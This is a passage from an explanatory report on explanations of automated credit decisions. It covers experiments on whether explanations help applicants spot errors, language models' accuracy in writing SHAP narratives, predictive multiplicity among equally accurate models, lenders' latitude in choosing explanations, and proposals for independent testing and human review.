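Nearly all participants noticed the incorrect data, and the factor list and combined version helped slightly. But the more participants learned about how the algorithm worked, the less often they challenged its faulty logic. Adding the decision rule to the combined version had the largest single effect, reducing detection of the overweighted factor from 71% to 59%.

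The last two errors were partly a matter of opinion. Belton and colleagues counted a refusal as wrong if they predicted that the fictional applicant would not have missed a payment, but a real lender might reasonably refuse someone with recent debt collections. Participants could also have got both cases right by objecting whenever a high earner was refused. Only the wrong-data case had an error they could check, and checking it was unusually easy because they could see both the true and false figures. A refused applicant in the US generally has to order a credit report to make that comparison.

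The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the four was better than none.

### Why people may trust a wrong decision more

Schoeffer and colleagues' analysis suggests how an explanation can raise trust without improving understanding. People given more information felt better informed, and people who felt better informed trusted the system more. Once the analysis controlled for that feeling, the remaining effect of extra information on trust was slightly negative. Feeling informed doesn't depend on understanding the model or on the model being any good.

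The FCA results show the gap between confidence and performance more directly. Of the participants shown the data list, 72% felt confident that they could challenge an incorrect decision, compared with 76% of those shown the decision rule, who did worst at judging the decisions. The share who thought they had enough information rose from 62% to 78%. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense. This idea fits the results, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

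Schoeffer and colleagues argue that a good explanation of an untrustworthy system should lower trust in it. They used only one system, so they couldn't test whether their own explanations did this.

Misplaced trust matters most when the applicant is the only person likely to spot a mistake. Suppose someone with 50% utilization and one late payment applies to the invented lender from earlier sections. Their score should be 2.8 points, low enough for approval, but the credit bureau has wrongly recorded a second late payment. That raises the score to 3.6, and the lender refuses them. The notice lists "late payments". The applicant remembers paying late once, finds the reason convincing and doesn't order their credit report. If the notice had read "2 late payments in the past year", the mistake would have been obvious.

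Applicants are well placed to catch errors like this because they know their own history. Developers and validators still have to check whether a model gives debt collection too much weight, which is hard for applicants to judge.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a table of attributions into a few paragraphs of ordinary prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites earlier research in which people understood such text better than SHAP output and preferred it. But the text can be wrong even when it is easy to read.

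Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five language models on 100 refused applicants from the German Credit dataset. Each model received the applicant's details, averages for accepted applicants, and the three features with the largest SHAP values, whether those had helped or hurt the applicant. The researchers checked whether the text each model wrote correctly stated each feature's value, the direction of its effect and its rank in importance.

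| Language model | Value correct | Direction correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| Mistral Large | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| Ministral 14B | 92% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 61% | 74% |

With three features in each text, GPT-4o mini got a feature's direction wrong more than once per applicant on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about six such mistakes in 100 texts. These models represent the cheapest and most expensive kinds a lender might choose. Across all the study's datasets, the two most expensive models were the most accurate, and the two small ones made far more mistakes about direction.

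In most of the direction errors, the text plausibly but wrongly gave something that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. For example, having no checking account lowered predicted risk in this dataset, but it sounds like a weakness, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly. An applicant who opened an account because of that text would lose something that had counted in their favour.

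Some errors affected one group more than another. GPT-4o mini tended to name the checking account as the leading factor whatever the SHAP values were. The checking account was less often the leading factor for women, so the explanations named the correct factor for 65% of women and 90% of men. Hiding the applicant's sex from a language model doesn't prevent this kind of error, because the error comes from other details in the file.

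Careful instructions aren't enough to prevent misstatements. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes a system that gave a small language model the applicant's profile, the predicted risk, and the four strongest factors with their directions. The system also told the model not to use numbers. In one audited case, the text still reversed the direction of three of the four factors. This is a single example from a very small model, so it doesn't establish an error rate.

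Lenders can reduce the risk in two ways. For a US notice, they can pass on only the factors that counted against the applicant, which prevents the most common error. They can also check the text before sending it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts each feature's value, direction and rank from the text, compares them with the SHAP table and returns any mismatches for correction. This check can't detect faults in the attributions themselves.

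Van den Bulck and colleagues didn't test their texts on readers, so it isn't known how often a refused applicant would notice a plausible falsehood.

### Changing behaviour and correcting records

The best evidence on behaviour comes from people with real debts, but it concerns credit scores rather than reasons for refusal. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 US student-loan borrowers. A randomly chosen group received messages saying that they could view their FICO score. Compared with the other borrowers, this group later made fewer late payments and had slightly higher scores. In a survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their score, which may be why they became more careful.

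Reasons for refusal should be more useful than scores for deciding what to change, because a score shows borrowers roughly how lenders see them, while a reason identifies something that counted against them in one decision. But the borrowers in the experiment already had loans and received repeated messages, which may have worked partly as reminders. An adverse action notice usually arrives once, after bad news. No comparable field experiment appears to have tested whether the reasons in such notices affect how people borrow or repay, or whether they are later approved.

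Evidence on corrections is also indirect, because there seems to be no published figure for the share of notices that lead to a dispute or a corrected credit report. The Federal Trade Commission's 2012 study of credit report accuracy gives some idea of how common errors are. Researchers helped 1,001 consumers review their reports. About 26% found at least one potentially important error, 21% got a correction after a dispute, and 13% saw a score change. These people had expert help and weren't responding to a refusal, so the share of applicants who find an error on their own is likely to be much lower.

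A large lender could measure the effect of its notices fairly cheaply. It could choose at random which refused applicants get the usual phrases and which get the same phrases with the recorded values, such as the number of late payments. It could then work with the credit bureau to compare how many in each group ordered their report, disputed an entry and had it corrected.

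## What explanations leave hidden in automated lending

An applicant who understands an accurate explanation still learns only how one model assessed one application. They don't learn whether the decision was right, whether an equally good model would have approved them, or how the lender treats other applicants. Outsiders can investigate most of this only with access to the model or the lender's records, which a refusal letter doesn't provide.

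### Accurate reasons for a wrong decision

On the invented scorecard from the first section, an applicant with 90 points has about a 13% chance of default. If the lender refuses 100 such applicants, about 87 of them would have repaid, yet they could all receive an accurate list of reasons for the refusal.

Lenders knowingly refuse some applicants who would have repaid, because they can't tell in advance who will. But a refusal is wrong by the lender's own standard if the lender overestimated the applicant's risk and the true risk was below the cutoff. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) asked whether common explanation methods could help an applicant prove such an error.

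Researchers have concluded that explanation methods such as counterfactuals and LIME can't show a refused applicant that the decision was wrong, even if the applicant has sound intuitions about credit. A counterfactual explanation might show that the lender would refuse someone using 67% of their credit limit but approve an otherwise identical person using 66%. If the two should get the same decision, the model has misjudged one of them, but the mistake could be the approval. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. That may well be a fault in the model, but it proves only that some risk estimates for similar applicants are off, perhaps by too little to change any decision. Nearly every model has errors somewhere, so a lender could admit the fault and still stand by the refusal.

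These proofs don't cover the Shapley values that many US lenders use. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that Shapley values would do better, partly because one version they considered relies heavily on the model's scores for profiles far from the applicant's. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) is similarly pessimistic about counterfactuals after examining the ways a decision can go wrong.

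Lenders can check whether a model is right by validating it, which means comparing predicted default rates with what borrowers actually did. This comparison is much better evidence than a list of features, but it applies to groups of borrowers and mostly leaves out refused applicants. To get the missing data, a lender could approve a small random sample of people just below the cutoff, though this would lead to extra defaults. On the invented scorecard, 1,000 loans to people with 100 points would produce about 95 defaults, compared with 50 among people exactly at the cutoff.

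### Explanation and justification

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that applicants need a justification as well as a technical explanation of how the system reached its result. The justification gives reasons why the result was acceptable, based on the facts of the case, the law and the contract.

Górski compares this with a court, where people expect a judge to set out the facts and the law and connect them with an argument, not to report which neurons fired or how their mind wandered during the case. A judge who consults an expert can't simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should meet the same standard.

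For the invented applicant with 90% credit card utilization and three late payments, an explanation might attribute 2.9 risk points to card use and 2.5 to late payments. A justification would also state why the lender considers these facts relevant, how often people with similar records default, and how much risk the lender accepts. A regulator or court could check these claims.

Górski's evidence that technical explanations fail comes largely from studies in which legal and tax professionals struggled with the output of explanation tools. Ordinary applicants may cope better with simpler material. Most of the FCA's participants, for example, could pick out the main factor from a plain list.

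Lenders write justifications after the decision and mean them to persuade, so a lender could justify a refusal convincingly with reasons that had nothing to do with it, much as in the Citibank case. A justification is therefore useful only alongside an accurate explanation. Górski suggests that a language model could draft justifications from the output of explanation tools, with fixed rules to guard against invented facts. Language models often reversed the direction of a factor's effect in the tests described earlier, so someone would have to check each draft.

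### The lender chooses the explanation

The lender that refuses an applicant also chooses the explanation method, the reference group, the reason codes and the wording. If it has two defensible options for each of the last three, it can produce eight different notices for the same refusal, but the applicant sees only one. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, changing only the reference group changed the leading reason for about a third of refusals.

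In *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations don't serve their purpose when the two sides want different things. Someone contesting a refusal wants evidence against it, but lenders have little incentive to supply it, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out. Shanklin and colleagues warn that ambiguity about what counts as a good explanation can let companies choose ones that are hard to contest.

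A lender could run the same software several times and choose among the reasons it produces. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeatedly applied the same procedure to one high-confidence refusal by a neural network in the German Credit data, and the reasons varied substantially. For tree models, TreeSHAP with a fixed reference group avoids this variation.

A lender can also influence explanations through its choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that different types of model can make the same predictions but produce different SHAP attributions. In principle, a lender could therefore pick the model with the most harmless-looking explanations without changing any decisions. Researchers have also shown that models can be designed to mislead explanation tools. There seems to be no public evidence of how often lenders use any of these options.

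Regulators could limit lenders' freedom to choose how they generate reasons by prescribing a standard method and reference group. They would first have to agree on these, and the two benchmarks in the CFPB's commentary can produce different leading reasons. A single method might also suit some models badly. Requiring lenders to record their choices in advance and keep everything needed to regenerate any notice, including the software version and the reference group, would be easier. An examiner could then detect a lender that picked convenient reasons case by case, although the original choices might still favour the lender.

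*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes that companies attach a card to each explanation, describing how robust the explanation is and how to interpret it. Lenders would then have to explain the limits of the method instead of expecting applicants to know them. But the lender would be writing about its own explanation, so somebody else would need to check the card.

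### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can be equally accurate overall but misjudge different people. Marx, Calmon and Ustun called this predictive multiplicity in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019). An applicant refused by one model might have been approved by another that is just as accurate, and even a perfect explanation of the lender's model wouldn't reveal this.

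There doesn't seem to be a published figure for how many of a real lender's applicants this affects. The closest evidence is Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, where refitting the model with other software turned 13% to 22% of the narrowest approvals into refusals. The share among all applicants would be much lower, because most aren't so close to the cutoff.

The reasons for a decision can also vary a lot between models. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained neural networks of similar accuracy on German Credit. On average, two networks shared fewer than two of their five most important features for a given decision. German Credit is very small, though, and models trained on so little data tend to disagree more.

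Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, used larger datasets, including 244,107 mortgage records from New York in 2017. They trained 101 random forests on different random samples of the data and estimated how likely two of them were to agree about each person:

agreement = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1))

Here *B* is the number of models, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the numbers that predict each outcome. If the 101 models split 70 to 31, the agreement is 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Cooper and colleagues combined the models into a system that abstained when agreement fell below 0.75, meaning that fewer than 87 of the 101 predicted the same outcome. They also tried a version in which each of the 101 members was itself a combination of many forests. The table shows the false negative rate, the share of positive cases that a model wrongly classifies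 as negative.

| System | Hispanic or Latino applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| One random forest, on average | 10.1% | 9.4% |
| 101 forests, abstaining when they disagree | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| 101 combinations of forests, abstaining when they disagree | 8.0% | 5.8% |

Errors fell partly because the systems abstained on the hardest cases. The version with combinations abstained less often and made more mistakes. Abstaining made the predictions more reliable for both groups, but the gap between the groups grew from 0.7 percentage points to 1.1 and 2.2. The mortgage data record what lenders decided, not whether people repaid, so these error rates may not apply to predictions of default.

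Black and colleagues' system abstained less often, on 1% to 5% of cases in most of their tests. It combined ten neural networks and decided only when a statistical test showed a clear majority, which at the usual 5% significance level requires at least nine of the ten to agree. However, the networks differed only in their random starting values or in a single training record, a much smaller change than training on a new sample.

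A lender that doesn't want to combine models could still measure how much they disagree. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose a conflict ratio for each applicant, the share of comparable models that disagree with the majority. If 60 of 200 models would approve someone and 140 would refuse, the ratio is 0.3.

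Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this share also sets a minimum for the chance that a randomly chosen model makes the wrong decision about the applicant by the lender's own standard. Since 70% of the models refuse the applicant and 30% approve, at least 30% are wrong whichever decision is right. The result assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer one of the models.

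A ratio of 0.3 can mean that the decision is close, with all 200 models putting the applicant within a percentage point of the cutoff. It can also mean that the data aren't enough to tell how risky the applicant is, with estimates ranging from, say, 2% to 30%. The lender should therefore look at the spread of the estimates as well as the ratio.

The measurement needn't take much computation. In a test where Frohnapfel and colleagues knew the true amount of conflict, training 200 models on different samples revealed most of it, while training 10,000 on the same sample missed much of it. But the researchers counted any model within ten percentage points of the best accuracy as comparable. No lender would treat models that far apart as interchangeable, and a stricter limit would probably show less conflict. The researchers recommend that a person help decide the cases with high ratios, though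 they acknowledge that this goes further than the EU's AI Act requires.

Lenders also have a defence based on how they build models. *Comment*, a reply to the statistician David Hand's paper on progress in classification methods, describes how credit scorers avoid modelling choices where a small change would produce very different results. This practice is sensible, but a lender that relies on it as a defence should be able to show how the alternatives compared. Some disagreement between lenders is also useful to applicants, because if every lender used the same model, they would all refuse the same misjudged people.

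### What a single notice can't show

A lender might refuse 40% of applicants from one racial group and 20% from another, yet send every refused person a notice with the same accurate reason, such as "short credit history". Only someone who could compare all the decisions would see the gap. The notices also don't show whether the lender looked for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. Developers can almost certainly find such a model with some effort, according to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024).

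A lender may give no reasons to people it doesn't refuse. If a lender advertises a 7% loan in some neighbourhoods and a 12% loan in others, and approves everyone who applies, it never has to explain a refusal.

Policy rules can leave an applicant knowing only some of the reasons for a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that a correct but incomplete explanation gives the reader no sign that a second reason exists. Suppose a lender automatically refuses people who went bankrupt in the past two years, before it calculates a score. The notice correctly gives the bankruptcy as the reason. The applicant waits until the two years are up, applies again, and only then learns that their score is also too low.

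Lenders could solve part of the problem by disclosing the recorded values they used. Applicants usually know only what they entered themselves, but their file may also contain duplicate entries or court records that belong to someone with the same name. Disclosure is the best-supported remedy here, since nearly all the FCA's participants spotted a false entry when they could compare it with the truth. It should also be fairly cheap because the lender already has the values. Disclosure wouldn't reveal anything about marketing, pricing or other applicants, which only an investigator with wider access could examine.

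### Secrecy and independent testing

Lenders and suppliers such as SCHUFA defend secrecy mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. The National Consumer Law Center sees the opacity of lending models as a reason to strengthen protections against discrimination.

European courts have generally looked for a compromise. Górski reports that they have let companies disclose the types of data and the main factors in a score while keeping the source code and exact parameters secret. Companies don't have to give applicants enough information to recalculate their score. Górski adds, probably correctly, that even full disclosure of the code and weights would give most applicants nothing they could act on. But an expert acting for them could learn a lot by testing the model without seeing how it works inside.

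*Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a right to test models by changing their inputs, with licensed representatives running the tests in high-risk areas. It argues that people can cross-examine a human decision-maker but can only test a model. Models suit such tests because they produce exact scores. If an applicant scores 0.73 and needs 0.80, a representative can change one entry and see whether the new score reaches 0.80.

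Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting applicants run a limited number of such tests themselves, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* makes a similar proposal. The earlier applicant, whose bureau file wrongly showed two late payments instead of one, would need only one query with the correct figure to prove that the mistake had caused the refusal.

This kind of testing requires the lender to keep the version of the model that made the decision. That seems practical, since the banks in the ECB's workshops kept their models fixed between updates. Limiting queries would make it harder for competitors to copy the model or for applicants to game it. The tester would also need a way to confirm that the lender had supplied the model it actually uses.

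To find group patterns, an auditor would need much more, including past applications, outcomes, prices, policy rules and marketing records. Some evidence suggests that outsiders can do this work. CFPB examiners uncovered the car lenders' untested method of choosing reasons. An independent monitor has published at least four reports on the fairness of Upstart's lending model, and *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) cites two of them. Neither case shows how much outside access improves decisions.

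Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that lenders would find some of this costly, especially training several models that all meet fairness standards and answering everyone who sends in new information. They reply that it is questionable whether a lender should automate a decision at all if it can't support a proper challenge to that decision.

### Review by a person

A human reviewer can consider facts that the model never had. Suppose the invented applicant missed three payments during a stay in hospital and has since returned to work. The model counts the three missed payments whatever their cause, but a reviewer could decide that they aren't a sign of future trouble.

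Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the lender estimates the risk perfectly both with and without that evidence. Real reviewers don't have perfect estimates, so they have to judge how much a hospital stay matters, and they may be too generous to applicants who argue well.

Reviewers need the authority to overturn a refusal, enough time, and information beyond the score. The evidence that they have all three is weak, since at some of the ECB's banks the employee only explained the decision. The FCA's experiment suggested that too much detail about the algorithm may also make reviewers less critical. Its participants weren't professional underwriters, but a lender could still reasonably ask reviewers to assess the file before they see the model's reasons.

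Lenders could also test whether their reviewers judge applications independently of the model's score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) studied how sensitive college admissions staff were to scores by using the differences between two models, which had similar overall accuracy but placed 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the score range. A lender could do the same with two equally accurate credit models, showing each reviewer a score from one of them at random. If reviewers' decisions mostly followed whichever score they saw, the review would offer applicants little protection.
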